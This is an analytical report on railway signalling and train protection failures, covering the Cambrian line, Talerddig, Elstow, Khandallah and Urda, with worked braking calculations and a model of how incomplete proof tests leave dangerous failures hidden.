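RSSB, the industry's standards body, published the new standard, *Client safety assurance of high integrity software-based systems for railway applications*, in September 2022. Network Rail's licence obliges it to follow the standard or an equivalent. The ORR told RAIB that the standard brings together practices that projects should already have been using, so its value depends on whether customers now have the skills to apply them. Network Rail held briefings, and an RSSB group commissioned online training. RSSB credits the standard with a significant fall in incidents involving software in *New standard helps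 software reliability, improves safety, and saves £8.2m*, but this is an assessment of its own work.

The published evidence for Hitachi's review is thin. The ORR asked how the company recorded its safety analysis of degraded modes and used it to prevent future errors. Hitachi pointed the ORR to its previous answer, which described its management procedures in general terms. The ORR accepted the review as complete the following month.

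The technical remedy is more convincing. Since May 2022 the radio block centre has kept temporary restrictions in memory that survives a restart, so safety no longer depends on GEST sending them again or on signallers checking the flags. The ORR told RAIB in March 2024 that tests had shown the 2017 failure could not recur. It added that testing cannot fully guarantee software, and that the case for the new system's integrity depends on its having been developed to the required standards. Bearfield and colleagues point out that nobody has clearly proven a link between following those standards and the failure rate a system achieves.

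In the meantime, the railway had relied on procedures. At first, staff had to re-enter every restriction by hand after a restart and send out a test train. Later, they had to restart the system a second time and check the reloaded restrictions against the SILAM log. Maintenance staff also checked daily that trains were receiving the restrictions. This provided the independent check that the design had lacked, using a log that already existed in 2017.

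RAIB had suggested adding or modifying equipment to retain data, if appropriate. Network Rail replied that a suitable data logger would be slow and costly to develop as a separate project, and the ORR at first expected one as part of a wider upgrade. In May 2021 the ORR told RAIB that a maintenance instruction had met the recommendation. The instruction tells staff how to save the data after a wrong-side failure, before restarting anything. This works only if staff recognise the failure as wrong-side before they try the usual remedy, a restart.

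## Talerddig, Elstow and Khandallah: collisions the last line of protection did not prevent

On 21 October 2024, a train that should have waited in a passing loop at Talerddig, on the Cambrian lines, slid through it and hit an oncoming train. The signalling system was the same one in use seven years earlier, when trains ran there without their temporary speed limits. The signalling had applied the brakes and the brakes were sound, but the equipment that should have put sand on the slippery rails released none. In June 2026, trains ran past red signals at Elstow, near Bedford, and at Khandallah in Wellington, New Zealand. Only the Talerddig inquiry is complete, so it gives the firmest answer on whether anyone could have known that a protective device would not work.

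### How a train with working brakes failed to stop

RAIB's *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig, Powys* (2026) is the final report on the accident. Train 1J25, a westbound train carrying 31 people, had a movement authority to a block marker, a trackside sign inside the loop. It was supposed to stop there while train 1S71 passed on the other track. ETCS, the part of ERTMS that supervises speed, intervened twice.

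| Event | Speed of 1J25 | Distance from the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Driver shuts off power | 125 km/h | 1,900 metres before |
| Driver selects the second of three braking steps | 94 km/h | 730 metres before |
| ETCS applies the full service brake | 91 km/h | 640 metres before |
| ETCS applies the emergency brake | 80 km/h | 500 metres before |
| Train passes the marker | 54 km/h | 0 |
| Train leaves the loop | 33 km/h | About 190 metres beyond |
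| Train hits 1S71, which is moving at 11 km/h | 39 km/h | 1,080 metres beyond |

One passenger died after striking a table, and four people suffered serious injuries.

A train's wheel brakes can slow it only through friction between wheel and rail, which railways call adhesion and express as a coefficient, μ. On level track, a train cannot slow at more than μ times g, the acceleration due to gravity. Full braking on these class 158 trains gives about 0.88 metres per second per second, or 9 percent of g, so it needs a μ of at least 0.09. RAIB's simulations gave a peak μ of about 0.06 on the approach to the marker. Once wheels begin to slide, the usable friction falls below the peak, and in the loop the train slowed at only 0.29 to 0.39 metres per second per second.

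At the normal braking rate, a train travelling at 80 km/h (22.2 metres per second) stops in

d = v²/2a = 22.2²/(2 × 0.88) ≈ 280 metres.

At a deceleration of 0.34 metres per second per second, the middle of the range in the loop, train 1J25 needed about 730 metres to stop, but it had only 500. The emergency brake could not make up the difference, because on a class 158 it applies the same force as the full service brake.

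Beyond the loop, the line descends at 1 in 56, which adds about 0.18 m/s² of acceleration. The coefficient of friction between wheel and rail (μ) fell to about 0.035, and the train gained a little speed on the descent with its brakes fully applied.

A μ of 0.06 was not unusual for Talerddig in October, since the industry's manual gives 0.05 to 0.09 as typical of autumn mornings. A storm had brought down leaves the day before. Network Rail had cleaned the rails with water jets that evening, but a light shower shortly before the train arrived had probably left them damp.

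### What the signalling assumed about braking

ETCS calculates when to intervene using the braking performance that engineers have entered for each type of train. For the Cambrian lines, they took the figures from an industry standard that assumed "normal" adhesion without giving it a value. Network Rail explained in a 2010 document that allowing for every level of adhesion would make the system too conservative in ordinary conditions, and that drivers would have to adapt when adhesion was very low. This choice was reasonable in itself, because a system designed for the worst rails in October would make trains brake far too early for the rest of the year.

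But the project also used ETCS supervision to justify smaller safety margins. Lines with conventional signals normally keep 180 metres clear beyond a stop signal in case a driver misjudges the braking. The project obtained an exemption in 2009, and the margin beyond the Talerddig marker was 81 metres. Its seven-page overrun risk assessment covered the whole route and did not examine any particular location. It cited a maximum rate of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, per train, for exceeding the permitted speed or distance. At Talerddig, ETCS commanded braking as designed, but the train still overran.

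The full 180 metres would not have been enough either, because the train was still moving at 33 km/h after about 190 metres. A detailed assessment would have had a better chance of preventing the accident. It would have had to consider the slippery, steep descent onto a single line that began just beyond the marker, and RAIB thinks this might have led to a longer margin or a lower approach speed.

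The weakness of the braking assumption was already known. In January 2007 RAIB recommended that Network Rail review what ERTMS assumed about low adhesion. The ORR reported in 2014 that the review had been done, although RAIB noted that a planned standard on braking for ERTMS trains had still not been published. Before the Cambrian system entered service, the ORR had also sought assurance about low adhesion and was told that trials would improve understanding of it. A computer storage problem in 2017 destroyed many of the ORR's later records, so RAIB could not establish how the concern was resolved.

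RAIB found no evidence that any of the companies involved had recognised that safety on the line now depended heavily on the trains' sanders. It calls this mismatch between the safety models of the signalling and the trains a possible underlying factor.

### The sander and the button that tested it

Sand roughens the contact between wheel and rail and breaks up leaf film. The automatic sander on a class 158 works in three steps:

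1. The wheel slide protection, which eases the brake on any wheels turning too slowly, detects a slide and closes an electrical contact to request sand.
2. If the train is in the second braking step or above, current reaches the sand valve. It has to pass through an isolation switch in the cab and a relay that blocks sanding at very low speed.
3. The valve opens, and compressed air blows sand through two hoses onto the rails at the third pair of wheels.

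RAIB found both hoses on the leading vehicle blocked, mainly with leaf material. Its tests suggested that a working sander would have blown the plugs out, so it took the blockage as a sign that the sander had already stopped working. It then found two electrical faults, either of which would have disabled the system. The isolation switch no longer conducted properly, probably because its contacts had oxidised after long disuse. The low-speed relay had an intermittent break that light pressure on its case could trigger.

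RAIB concluded that one or both faults had probably disabled the sander, and that the relay was the more likely cause. The switch had worked nine days before the accident, and its fault may well have developed in the months between the collision and RAIB's tests in January 2025.

Staff had checked the sander repeatedly, mostly with a test button beside the sand hopper. The button sent current to the valve, bypassing both the switch and the relay.

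| Check | Method | Could it reveal the electrical faults? |
|---|---|---|
| Annual delivery test, 25 September | Test button, held for 30 seconds | No |
| Depot examination, 12 October | Wheel slide protection triggers the sander | Yes, if the fault was present at that moment |
| Refuelling check, night of 19 to 20 October | Test button | No |
| Preparation for service, 20 October | Test button | No |
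| Preparation for service, 21 October | None, because the platform blocked access to the button | No |
| Driving | No cab indication that sand is flowing | No |

On the evening of the accident, the driver had no way of knowing that the sander was not working. It had passed the last test that could have found the fault, either because the fault developed afterwards or because the relay was working that day. Until the next depot examination, up to a fortnight later, every successful press of the button would have strengthened the false belief that the sander worked.

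The button's wiring had always left out part of the circuit, so the operator, Transport for Wales Rail, could have known this much earlier, but RAIB found that the company had not understood it. After the accident, the operator rewired the buttons to include the switch and the relay. The test can now detect a steady fault in either, but an intermittent relay can still work during the test and fail on the next journey. A sensor that confirmed the flow of sand would detect that failure, and Angel Trains, which owns the trains, is reviewing the available technology.

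The sander made enough difference to decide the outcome. In RAIB's simulations, a train delivering 2 kg of sand a minute stopped before the marker. RAIB also modelled 0.72 kg a minute, the rate it measured with the incorrectly fitted parts and partly squeezed hose it found on the same vehicle. At that rate, the train would probably still have stopped inside the loop, but this result is less certain because nobody had validated the simulator for so little sand.

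### The driver's warnings and the second sander

The train also carried an emergency sander, which used its own supply of compressed nitrogen and had lights in the cab to show that it was ready. It was working, but the driver did not press the plunger. RAIB simulated what would have happened if the driver had:

- When ETCS applied the emergency brake, the train would have stopped just past the marker.
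- When the train passed the marker, it would have stopped just beyond the loop.
- As it left the loop, it would have stopped just past the point where 1S71 had orders to stop.
- At 75 seconds after the marker, it would probably still have hit 1S71, but at about 14 km/h.

The driver had never used the device, did not recall any training on it and expected the grip to improve, as it had before. The deceleration in the loop gave some support to that expectation, because at that rate the train could have stopped shortly after entering the single line.

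Speed also contributed. The limit on the approach falls from 130 km/h to 115, then 95, and finally 50 for trains entering the loop by this track. The cab screen normally warns of a lower limit in stages, but where limits are close together, the warnings for one can hide the early stages for the next. In two of RAIB's three test runs, the first notice of the 50 km/h limit appeared 14 to 15 seconds before ETCS would apply the brakes. In the third, the driver got only a later-stage warning, less than nine seconds before the brakes would apply. The equipment does not record these warnings, so RAIB could not establish exactly what the driver of 1J25 saw. It calculated that if the driver had kept the brakes lightly applied instead of coasting for a few seconds, the train would have stopped about 30 metres past the marker, even without sand.

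Transport for Wales Rail, the operator, could not readily use the evidence of this problem in its signalling recordings because it lacked the software to analyse them. The signalling recorder on the other train in the collision showed that ETCS had applied the service brake 17 times in 21 days. Managers looked for interventions in the ordinary data recorder, which does not identify them, and found far fewer than there were. The ORR had raised the problem of hidden warnings years earlier and been told that a 2012 upgrade would fix it.

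RAIB made nine recommendations. It asked RSSB to revise the standards for sanders so that tests prove the whole electrical circuit and staff can readily identify a failure, and asked Angel Trains to do the same for the class 158 design. It asked Network Rail to re-examine the assumptions behind its simple overrun assessment for the Cambrian lines, and to consider having future systems automatically stop nearby trains when one needs emergency braking. It also asked the operator to improve drivers' emergency training and find out how they use ERTMS in practice. Under a revised industry standard, issued in March 2025, a railway can no longer rely on a generic assessment merely because it has automatic train protection.

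In an earlier accident in 2010, a train overran Stonegate station in Sussex by 4 km. Its automatic sanders were not working either, almost certainly because the hoppers were empty.

### Elstow: a red signal that the train passed at 58 mph

At Elstow on 19 June 2026, a fault in a safety device, the Automatic Warning System (AWS), applied the brakes on the 15:50 from Nottingham to London and brought it to an unexpected stop on the Midland Main Line, according to Gordons LLP's *RAIB releases publication on collision between two passenger trains* (2026). At about 5:15 pm, the 16:40 from Corby ran into the back of the Nottingham train at about 49 mph, killing the Corby train's driver, Shaun Burton, and injuring 162 people.

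AWS warns a driver about the signal ahead. A magnet between the rails triggers a bell or chime in the cab if the signal is green, and a horn if it is yellow or red. The driver must acknowledge the horn by pressing a button within a few seconds, or the brakes come on. After that, the driver controls the braking. The horn is the same for yellow and red, so a driver who has acknowledged it can still run past a red.

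The signals behind the stopped train were working. Black Country Radio's *Train driver who died in crash that injured 100* reports RAIB's first findings that the Corby train passed two yellows before it reached the red, and that images from its forward-facing camera show the red light. According to the fuller interim report of 1 October, summarised in White's *Interim report released on Elstow train collision in Bedfordshire*, the train passed the red signal, WH154, at 58 mph, sped up, and braked only ten seconds before the impact.

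Britain has a second device for this situation, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which applies the emergency brakes if a train passes a red signal. The drivers' union Aslef said that this part of the line did not have it and that it could have prevented the collision, according to the Morning Star. That is the union's account and not an RAIB finding, but a rough calculation supports the second half of it. Turner (2026), in *RAIB says East Midlands train hit 76mph after Bedford Train Crash warning*, gives a speed of 76 mph after an AWS warning. If that was the speed when the driver braked, the train slowed from 34.0 to 21.9 metres per second in ten seconds, a rate of about 1.2 metres per second per second, which is plausible for emergency braking. At the same rate, a train stops from 58 mph in

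25.9²/(2 × 1.2) ≈ 280 metres.

The Corby train accelerated for some distance from the signal, then covered about 280 metres in its last ten seconds. Automatic braking at WH154 would therefore have stopped it well short of the other train. This conclusion assumes that the speed reported by a news site is correct and that the brakes would perform equally well in both cases.

If Aslef is right about TPWS, the gap at Elstow differed in kind from the one at Talerddig. The railway could have found the Elstow gap without testing anything, because its records should list the signals that have the device.

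Hutchinson (2026), in *Bedford train crash report highlights technical faults and missed warnings*, writes that the October report revealed technical faults and a sequence of missed warnings and unrecognised alarms. RAIB is still examining why the train passed the red signal. In June it could not yet say what indication the driver had received from his own AWS equipment. The remedy would be different if he had cancelled a warning horn than if the equipment had given the wrong indication. The ORR announced in June that it is conducting a separate investigation under health and safety law (ORR, 2026).

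### Khandallah: a trip lever that did not activate

The accident at Khandallah on 6 June 2026 also followed a fault that should have been harmless. TAIC, New Zealand's Transport Accident Investigation Commission, published its interim report in October. At about 6:50 pm, the signalling falsely registered the single line south of the station as occupied. A northbound train was in that section, so the system appeared to have detected two trains there and displayed a silent error message on the controller's screen. The message disappeared after 25 seconds, when the northbound train moved into the station. The false reading remained and held the southbound departure signal at red.

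The same train returned about 15 minutes later with eight passengers. The signal before the station indicated that the next might be red. The departure signal was red, and the points beyond it were set for a runaway line, a short dead end that keeps an overrunning train off the single track. The train manager closed the doors and pressed a button that lit a green light in the cab to show that the train was ready to leave the platform. The driver then applied power, and the train passed the red signal.

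A mechanical train stop protects against this error without electronics on the train:

1. A device beside the rail stands in the path of a lever on the outside of the train.
2. As the train passes, the device knocks the lever.
3. The lever activates the train's brakes, whatever the driver is doing.

At Khandallah the train stop was on the runaway line. The train passed the signal at 7:06:12, and the emergency brake came on in the same second. The train passed the train stop at 7:06:14, but the lever did not activate. At 7:06:16 the train lost power and immediately hit a concrete stop block at 33 km/h. The driver and train manager went to hospital, and four passengers had minor injuries. Train control received no emergency alert and learned of the crash from the emergency services, which passengers and neighbours had called.

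The lever's failure probably made little difference to the crash. The emergency brake had already been on for two seconds, so the lever would only have triggered braking that was already under way. The train stop was also too close to the block for the lever to have helped much by itself. At 1.2 metres per second per second, the rate estimated for Elstow, a train needs about 35 metres to stop from 33 km/h. This train took two seconds to get from the train stop to the block, a distance of roughly 20 metres. Even if rounding in the recorded times makes the gap three seconds, the distance is too short.

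The failure is still a serious warning about the equipment. A trip lever operates only when a train runs past a train stop, so years of normal service provide no evidence that it works. At another signal, with no runaway line and no prior brake application, it might be the only thing that stops the train. TAIC has not reported when this lever was last tested.

Over the weekend of the crash, the acting transport minister, Winston Peters, said the network had "multiple layers of safety" and pointed to the runaway line, as Newstalk ZB reported. The runaway line did keep the train off the single track. Trap points, which deliberately derail a train before it can reach another line, provided comparable protection at the western end of Talerddig's loop from 1968 until 1986. RAIB did not recommend restoring them, because modern practice generally limits them to depots, yards and sidings, where trains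 move slowly and without passengers. Train 1J25 left the Talerddig loop at 33 km/h, the same speed at which the Wellington train hit the concrete.

TAIC is still investigating. It has not yet explained the false track reading, why the driver passed the red signal, whether the driver or some other device applied the emergency brake, or why the lever failed. Without an explanation for the lever's failure, it is not yet clear whether the same fault could affect other trains.

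## Urda, 2026: a collision after automatic protection failed and staff took over

On 28 October 2026, a computer fault shut down the automatic protection on part of Spain's Madrid–Seville high-speed line. The trains stopped, as designed. Staff knew at once that the protection was down, unlike at Fort Totten, where the track circuit had failed silently. About six minutes later, a controller in Madrid began a call authorising one of the stopped trains to continue at normal speed. It ran into the back of another train outside Urda station, in Toledo province, and 69 people died.

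The cause is still under investigation. Most of the public evidence comes from the investigators' first note, the transport minister's statements, published recordings of the control centre's calls, and the trains' GPS positions.

### What LZB does and how trains run without it

LZB (from the German for continuous train control) exchanges data with each train through a cable laid between the rails. González (2026) explains in *Double failure revealed in Toledo train disaster* that it continuously monitors the trains' movements and brakes them automatically in certain dangerous situations. The Madrid–Seville line has used it for around three decades.

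Losing LZB is a right-side failure, because the trains stop. Abraham reports in *What caused Spain's deadly train crash that killed 69?* that the loss halted traffic on 63 km of line, where the authorities believe there were six trains. The minister, Óscar Puente, said in a preliminary explanation that the computers in the LZB installation at Urda had stopped communicating with one another. Until LZB was working again, it could not prevent trains from colliding.

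Adif, the state company that manages the track, then let traffic resume under a fallback called BSL (*bloqueo de señalización lateral*), in which signals beside the track keep trains apart. Controllers at Adif's centre in Atocha station, Madrid, authorised each driver by telephone, using coded instructions. Praza Pública's *Avarías, instrucións e "factores ambientais"* (2026) describes two of these codes:

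- LZB3 tells the driver to run on sight, slowly enough to stop short of any obstacle on the track.
- LZB4 allows the driver to run at normal speed.

Under LZB3, the driver checks by sight that the track is clear. Under LZB4, a high-speed train cannot stop within the distance its driver can see, so the controller must know that no train is standing ahead. Puente said that with a train stopped ahead and a signal at red, the Renfe train should have stayed where it was or at least received an order to proceed at reduced speed.

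A train at 40 km/h can stop in a much shorter distance than one at high speed. *Why did the alarms at Atocha's control post not go off* (Igea, 2026) gives stopping distances of at least 2 km from 200 km/h and 4 km from 300 km/h, which correspond to braking at about 0.8 m/s². At that rate, a train at 40 km/h stops in about 77 metres.

But at 40 km/h, a train takes about 95 minutes to cover the 63 km that had lost protection, compared with 19 minutes at 200 km/h. This gives controllers a strong reason to allow normal speed whenever they believe the track is clear.

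### From the restart to the collision

Both trains were heading from Madrid to Seville. The front train belonged to Iryo, a private operator, and the one behind was an AVE, a high-speed train run by the state operator Renfe. Vicente (2026) reconstructed the morning in *Historia de cuatro trenes parados* from Renfe's published GPS positions and the recorded calls. Iryo doesn't publish positions, so he inferred its train's location from the calls and the point of impact.

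| Time (am) | Renfe's AVE | Other trains |
|---|---|---|
| 7:54 | Waiting to leave Madrid | The Iryo leaves Madrid |
| 8:04 | Leaves Madrid, four minutes late | The Iryo is ten minutes ahead |
| About 8:30 | Still running | LZB fails, and the Iryo stops at the entry signal for Urda |
| About 8:32 | Stops at km 91, some 27 km behind the Iryo | The Iryo is stationary |
| 8:36 | The call that authorises it to continue begins, and lasts about three minutes | The Iryo is stationary |
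| About 8:39 | Stationary | An AVE bound for Madrid stops on the other track, at km 125.2 |
| 8:43 | Starts to move | A regional high-speed train stops behind the Madrid-bound AVE |
| About 8:52 | Approaching Urda | The Madrid-bound AVE restarts, very slowly |
| 8:53 | Hits the Iryo at km 118.8 | The Iryo is still stationary |

Adif had also told the Iryo's driver to resume, but he reported that his equipment prevented him from completing the reset after the automatic stop. Renfe said on the day that it did not know why the Iryo had remained stopped.

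GPS evidence indicates that the AVE was moving for about ten minutes. Many early reports said 17 minutes, from 8:36 to 8:53, but that is the time from the start of the call. The train covered about 27.8 km, which gives an average of 167 km/h over ten minutes but only 98 km/h over 17. The higher average fits much better with the other speed estimates. Vicente calculated averages of more than 200 km/h between some of the AVE's positions, and the investigators estimated that it hit the Iryo at between 160 and 200 km/h.

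These investigators belong to the AITAT, Spain's new accident investigation authority. *La AITAT detalla el accidente de Urda en su primer informe* (Bustos, 2026) summarises the note the AITAT issued after 24 hours. The AVE's leading car drove into the last car of the Iryo, and both cars ended up overturned at the foot of the embankment. The rest of the AVE derailed, as did all but the first two cars of the Iryo. A piece of bent rail went through one of the AVE's cars.

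If the AVE was running at 200 km/h and had slowed to 160 km/h by the time it hit the Iryo, it had braked for only about 700 metres. If it hit at 200 km/h, it had hardly braked. Investigators need the data from the train's recorder to establish the exact speed.

The Iryo carried 152 people and the AVE 386. Malagaes' *Urda* (2026) reported 68 deaths on the evening of the collision, 44 on the Iryo and 24 on the AVE. On those figures, about 29 percent of the people on the stationary Iryo died, compared with 6 percent on the AVE that hit it. The toll reached 69 the next day. Bustos' *One month since the Urda tragedy* (2026) reported that it was still 69 a month later, when about 20 people remained in hospital.

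### What the control centre knew

The Iryo had not disappeared from the system, and its driver had told the controller that he could not restart. El Español, which published Vicente's reconstruction, reported that Adif had ordered the AVE to pass a signal. Puente said a signal was at red when the controller gave the order. If it was the same signal, the order overrode the part of the fallback system that was still working. The AVE's driver had also received an alert about another train ahead, according to Praza Pública.

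The Atocha centre monitors the whole high-speed network in real time. Igea calculates that at least five people on duty should have been watching the track or the two trains, and asks why nobody warned the AVE's driver. There was time to warn him. The call that authorised him ended at about 8:39, and the train stood still for another four minutes. Even a minute before the impact, a train running at 200 km/h would have been 3.3 km from the Iryo, far enough away to stop if the driver had braked immediately.

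Nobody has yet publicly explained why this didn't happen. In the recordings, the controllers give orders to several trains amid a lot of noise and repeatedly consult one another. That suggests they were struggling to keep track of who had authorised what, but the investigators had not been able to question them when they issued their note. It is also unclear whether the centre had an alarm for this situation. Diario de León's *Urda* (2026), based on the AITAT's note, mentions safety barriers that did not act but does not make clear which ones.

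The best evidence that the mistake was not a one-off is that it also happened with another train. Sáiz-Pardo (2026), in *Urda rail investigation reveals third train continued on opposite track*, reports that that train's driver refused an incorrect instruction to run at normal speed. According to Puente's account in El Español, the driver said he could not run normally, and the control centre agreed. The two Renfe trains on the other track also moved off slowly, running on sight.

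The centre was therefore giving different instructions to trains in similar circumstances, and one wrong instruction did no harm because a driver knew the rule and objected. Why the AVE's driver did not object depends on what the controller told him about the track ahead and how he understood the alert in his cab. He may reasonably have assumed that a controller giving an order after the alert had taken it into account.

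### The dispute over the cause

Puente called the controller's order "erroneous" and "inexplicable". The recordings support "erroneous", since the controller gave the code for normal speed when a train was standing on the same track. "Inexplicable" is harder to defend, because the noise, the number of stopped trains and the similar mistake with another driver are all possible explanations. Vicente reports that the government leaked the calls to the press, so the selection may favour its account. Puente also said, as Igea notes, that responsibility could not rest with one individual, but critics mostly responded to his emphasis on the order.

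Renfe said its train "continued its journey as instructed". The recordings support this on permitted speed, but they don't establish whether the driver responded correctly to every signal and warning on the way to Urda. Sources at Adif, which is state-owned like Renfe, said on the day of the collision that it was "too early to know the cause", while ministry sources said the investigation was focusing on possible human error.

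The unions objected to the focus on the controller. Raquel Ayllón, of the controllers' union SCF, said human error was understandable but regular failures of the safety system were not. The unions said controllers had repeatedly asked for more staff while their workload grew. Diego Martín, of the drivers' union SEMAF, said LZB had gone offline repeatedly and Adif should have replaced it some time ago. Pepa Páez, of the CCOO union, also wanted investigators to examine the wider system.

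Some evidence supports the unions' complaint about reliability. The newspaper Sur in English, which published González's article, reported that AVE drivers from Málaga had found the signalling faulty at the same place the day before the collision. El Español reported that Adif had acknowledged 13 incidents with the signals or track on this stretch since Puente became minister. But the earlier signalling fault may have been a different one, and some of the 13 incidents may have had nothing to do with LZB.

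Spanish engineers defended the safety of LZB and pointed instead to poor maintenance of the network, according to another report in Sur in English. They and the drivers disagree about whether the technology itself was the problem. LZB stopped the trains when it failed, which supports the engineers on safety but does not resolve the complaint about reliability.

Adif had already planned to replace LZB with ERTMS. *Los informes recuperados de ADIF revelan que el fallido LZB debió retirarse* (Barro, 2026) describes project papers under which Urda was to be running on ERTMS after 36 months, in 2024, and the whole project was to take 52 months. If Adif had kept to that schedule, this LZB fault could not have occurred in October 2026. But ERTMS can also fail, as it did on the Cambrian line, and staff would still need a safe way to restart the trains.

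The minister's explanation and the unions' are compatible, because the risk depends on both equipment failures and human error. Suppose protection fails n times a year, each failure requires k telephone authorisations, and a controller gives the wrong one with probability p. The expected number of wrong authorisations a year is then

n × k × p.

If there were ten failures a year, six calls per failure and one mistake per 1,000 calls, there would be 0.06 wrong authorisations a year, or about one every 17 years. Not all would be dangerous, since the track ahead is often clear. Better maintenance reduces n, better staffing and procedures reduce p, and halving either halves the number of wrong authorisations. The formula probably understates the unions' case, because p is likely to rise when several trains stop at once and too few controllers are handling the calls.

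La Región's *Iryo reclama revisar todos los protocolos de seguridad* (2026) reports that Iryo has joined the drivers in asking for a limit of 40 km/h whenever LZB is unavailable. The controller would no longer choose the speed, so a driver with a wrong authorisation could still stop in time if he kept to the limit and could see far enough ahead. But a limit given by telephone would depend on the driver obeying it unless other equipment enforced it. The limit would also make every LZB failure much more disruptive, which would put more pressure on Adif to prevent them.

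### The investigations so far

Parliament created the AITAT, an independent authority for rail, maritime and civil aviation accidents, through BOE's *Ley 2/2024, de 1 de agosto* (2024). In summer 2026 it took over from the CIAF, a commission that reported to the transport ministry. The EU had criticised the CIAF for attributing the 2013 derailment at Angrois, near Santiago de Compostela, to driver error without examining deeper organisational causes. The AITAT's independence matters at Urda because the minister responsible for the railway offered his own explanation on the day of the collision.

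In its first note, the AITAT attributed the collision to a "chain" of faults, instructions and actions, but kept every hypothesis open (Rivero, Gómez and Arráez, *Informe preliminar de la tragedia de Urda*, 2026). When it issued the note, it had not interviewed the drivers or analysed the trains' recorders (Euronews, *Primer informe de Urda*, 2026). The sequence of events is fairly secure because the calls, GPS positions and wreckage agree on most of it. The exact speed and the reasons for the LZB failure and the controller's order remain provisional.

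The Objective's *El controlador de Adif se niega a declarar ante la Guardia Civil* (2026) reports that the controller declined to give a statement to the Guardia Civil, the police force investigating the collision. Diario Jaén's *El operario del centro de control de Adif rechaza declarar* says he also refused to speak to the accident investigators. An earlier report that he gave a statement on the afternoon of the collision therefore appears to be wrong.

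A criminal inquiry is running alongside the technical one. *Los próximos pasos de la investigación judicial secreta del accidente de Urda* (Lillo, 2026) describes how the judge, Aristea Afroditi Ortiz, quickly secured the evidence at the site and seized both trains' recorders. The criminal inquiry is secret, so its evidence may not become public for some time.

After the collision, European prosecutors also opened an investigation into suspected fraud in the funding for renewing the line's safety systems. Chávarri (2026), in *La Fiscalía Europea investiga un presunto fraude en los fondos*, reports that Guardia Civil investigators went to Adif, to the national rail safety agency and to the Court of Auditors. Fraud has not been proven, but if it is, it might help explain why LZB was still in use at Urda two years after its planned replacement.

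In mid-November the EU's rail agency came to Spain to help the AITAT, according to El Español's *La Agencia Ferroviaria de la UE llega a España* (2026). The agency had also visited the site of January's accident at Adamuz, on the same line, where 46 people died after one train derailed and another hit it.

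## Why tests, alarms and backup systems miss silent failures

At Urda, staff knew at once that the automatic protection was down. In the seven cases below, the people relying on the equipment had no effective warning that anything was wrong.

| Case | What was false | How long it lasted | Data that showed it | Check that should have caught it | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosslyn, 2005 | A track circuit read as clear with a train on it | On and off for more than 16 years | Archived track records | Routine shunt test | Two train operators who saw a train ahead |
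| Fort Totten, 2009 | The same | Five days | Track records and alarms | Shunt test after the repair | Nobody before the collision |
| Joo Koon, 2017 | CBTC data left out all or half of a train | Over two and a half hours | The old track circuits | None; nothing compared the two systems | Nobody before the collision |
| Cambrian line, 2017 | A screen showed speed limits that trains were not receiving | About 11 hours | A maintenance log and the trains' recorders | The signallers' check of the screen | The fourth driver |
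| Hong Kong, 2019 | A backup computer had no record of a conflict between routes | About 20 months in the software | None until engineers simulated the drill | Factory and track tests | Nobody before the collision |
| Talerddig, 2024 | Button tests suggested that a sander worked | Unknown; it had passed a fuller test nine days earlier | None; no sensor measured the flow of sand | Depot examination | Investigators |
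| Khandallah, 2026 | A trip lever seemed ready to stop the train | Unknown | None published | A test of the lever | Investigators |

Elstow is missing from the table because it may not have involved a silent failure. The first train was standing at signal WH152, according to Railnews (2026), and the signal behind it was red, so the railway had detected the train. It is less clear whether the second train's warning system worked.

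At Rosslyn, Fort Totten, Joo Koon and on the Cambrian line, the railway already had data that contradicted the false indication, but nobody compared the two in time. The seven cases can explain how checks fail, but they can't show how often checks fail, because a failure that a test catches early rarely leads to an accident investigation.

### What a proof test leaves undetected

Suppose a device fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ times a year, and staff test it every T years. Assume for now that the test reveals every failure and that staff repair the device immediately. The chance that it has failed by time t after a test is then about λt, as long as that number is small. The average over the whole interval is

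(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2.

In other words, a failure happens on average halfway between two tests and stays hidden for the other half of the interval.

Most tests reveal only some kinds of failure. Engineers call the share they reveal the proof test coverage, c. The remaining failures stay hidden until somebody replaces or rebuilds the device, after L years. The formula in Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime* therefore has two parts:

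cλT/2 + (1 − c)λL/2.

Control Global's *SIS* compares this to a separate clock for each kind of failure. A test resets only the clocks for failures it can reveal.

For illustration, assume one dangerous failure per 1,000 years of service (λ = 0.001), a test every three months (T = 0.25) and replacement after 30 years (L = 30).

| | Test reveals all failures | Test reveals 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
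| Chance of a hidden failure the test can reveal | 0.000125 | 0.0001125 |
| Chance of a hidden failure it cannot reveal | 0 | 0.0015 |
| Total | 0.000125 | About 0.0016 |
| Failing at any time, out of 3,000 circuits | About 0.4 | About 4.8 |

A 10 percent gap in test coverage makes the result about 13 times worse. Testing twice as often reduces that result by less than 4 percent, whereas raising coverage from 90 to 95 percent reduces it by 46 percent. *Safety*, an article for automation engineers, likewise says that the test interval matters little if the test misses the important failures.

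The reason a test misses a failure also matters. If technicians use a complete test but overlook one failure in ten at random, they will probably find the overlooked failure at the next test, three months later. The average chance of a hidden failure then rises only from 0.000125 to about 0.00015. Repeating a test helps catch failures missed through carelessness and intermittent faults like the one in the Talerddig relay, but not failures that the method cannot reveal. If crews at Rosslyn kept to a quarterly schedule, they tested the faulty circuit more than 60 times between 1988 and 2005, but they did so near the end of the block, where the shunt could still work.

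Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Testing and Maintenance*, give several reasons why proof tests are incomplete, and the railway cases illustrate them:

- **The procedure or tool is inadequate.** The manufacturer's quarterly checks for the Fort Totten modules covered voltages, frequencies and filters, but not stray signals that could imitate the real one. Some instructions told technicians to adjust a module if its readings were "radically" different from earlier ones, without defining the word. The NTSB concluded that a technician who followed the procedures would not have found the fault.
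- **Staff cannot safely or practically reproduce the real conditions.** Lundteigen and Rausand's example is that nobody would start a fire on an offshore platform to test its fire detectors. In the same way, staff preparing the Talerddig train could not make its wheels slide while it stood still, so they used a button that operated the sand valve directly.
- **Testing or repair introduces a fault.** The Fort Totten circuit began missing almost every train after a routine replacement and adjustment. The formula assumes a constant failure rate, so it understates the risk just after such work.

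A test can also remove the fault it is meant to find. When RAIB examined the sander's isolation switch, moving the lever a few times restored it, probably by scraping oxide off the contacts. If depot staff had done this during a routine check, the sander might have passed without anyone learning that the switch had failed. At Rosslyn, the circuit similarly recovered when engineers cut a cable tie.

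Rausand and Lundteigen's *Imperfect Proof-Testing* gives a fuller version of the formula from IEC 61508, an international safety standard, that includes repair time. In the example above, a failure that the test can reveal stays hidden for six weeks on average. If the repair then waits another six weeks while the device stays in use, the average time at risk doubles to twelve weeks. Taking the device out of service as soon as it fails a test avoids the extra six weeks of risk.

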